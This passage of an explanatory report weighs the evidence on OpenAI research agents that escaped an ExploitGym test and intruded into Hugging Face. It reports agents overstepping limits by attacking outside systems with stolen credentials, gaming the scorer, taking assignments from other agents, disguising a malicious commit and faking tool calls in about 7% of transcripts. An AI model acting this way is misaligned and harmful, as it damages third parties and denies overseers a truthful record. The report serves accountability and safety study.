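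An investigator who asked only which model attacked Hugging Face would miss this division of labour, which also affected what OpenAI had to shut down. OpenAI stopped using the research model and models derived from it. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public, but the public version had safeguards that the tested version lacked, so removing the test conditions mattered more for that model than withdrawing it.

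### Instructions and motive

The transcripts also show that OpenAI had started nearly all the agents on ExploitGym tasks, with instructions to use one particular flaw and a warning that other methods would count as failure. Wijk and colleagues found no instruction from OpenAI to attack Hugging Face. In the terms of the previous section, the agents chose their own means, but once they reached the board, they also received requests and assignments from other agents. When a transcript shows an agent obeying a message, the sender may therefore be another agent rather than a person.

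The first explanation of the agents' motive was that they wanted the answers to their test. According to the extracts quoted by skybrian, the only customer content they reached was solutions to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym, in five datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a more cautious version, which says only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to those benchmarks. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

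Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after reading the agents' reasoning. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes that counted as correct answers. They wrongly believed that a second check would examine how they had obtained the codes, and they went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool this imagined check. OpenAI's report still says that they were looking for solutions. The explanation from METR and Redwood fits the order of events better, because the agents had little need for answers they could already calculate. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this motive from commands and files alone, since someone looking for answers would search many of the same places as someone studying the scorer.

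Even a complete account of which agent took each step would not settle who is legally responsible. Prosecutors and courts would still have to decide that. Schneier asks why OpenAI is not facing charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped its creator's control.

### What people outside OpenAI could check

Evidence from outside OpenAI supports the main attribution. Hugging Face had its own server logs and those from the Modal sandbox, and it publicly attributes the attack to OpenAI's models. It says it cut off the intruder on 13 July. OpenAI's transcripts show its agents discovering at about that time that their credentials had stopped working, and one posted on the board that a Hugging Face token was now invalid. If the intruder had been a bystander who copied the agents' credentials, that would not explain why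 the agents lost access around the time Hugging Face shut the intruder out.

The files in the public repositories provide another check. For the SC Media article, researchers catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them without receiving any data from either company. The first upload came at 17:01 UTC on 11 July and the last at 01:38 on 12 July. According to the transcripts, the agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server at around 16:00 on 11 July, and many of them stopped running at around 01:30 the next morning. The overall sequence fits, but agreement to within a few minutes may be luck because Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct their times.

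These files were less helpful on motive. One tool searched for terms connected with the benchmark, which would have suggested to an outsider that somebody running that test was behind the intrusion. But they also included tools for copying disk backups and trying to reach a database, and SC Media found nothing in the files to distinguish the agents from an attacker with much broader aims.

Other companies confirmed parts of the story. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the "rogue agent" had used a customer's unprotected sandbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, credited OpenAI staff in its release notes with reporting eight flaws (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). The notes show that the flaws were real, but not that the agents exploited them. In an update to its original disclosure, OpenAI (2026) says that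 the security company CrowdStrike was helping to validate its findings. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so its involvement is a weaker check than evidence that somebody else collected.

Several important facts still depend on OpenAI's records: which model ran in each session, what instructions it received, how many agents took part and what they wrote in their reasoning. Hugging Face's timeline also relies on OpenAI for its account of how the agents got out of the test environment. METR and Redwood examined the transcripts directly, but OpenAI set the dates they could study, selected the transcripts with a keyword search and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report discloses. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Their remit did not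 include checking OpenAI's account of how it discovered the link on 19 and 20 July.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. In one case the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one that METR and Redwood received.

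Wijk and colleagues found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Tampering on that scale could hardly overturn the main attribution, because Hugging Face's logs record the attack from the receiving side. It could matter for narrower claims, such as which agent took a particular step, because the transcript may be the only evidence for many of them.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and some of their summaries were too charitable. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under a harmless commit message. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies in the model's analysis, but they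 were not confident they would have caught one.
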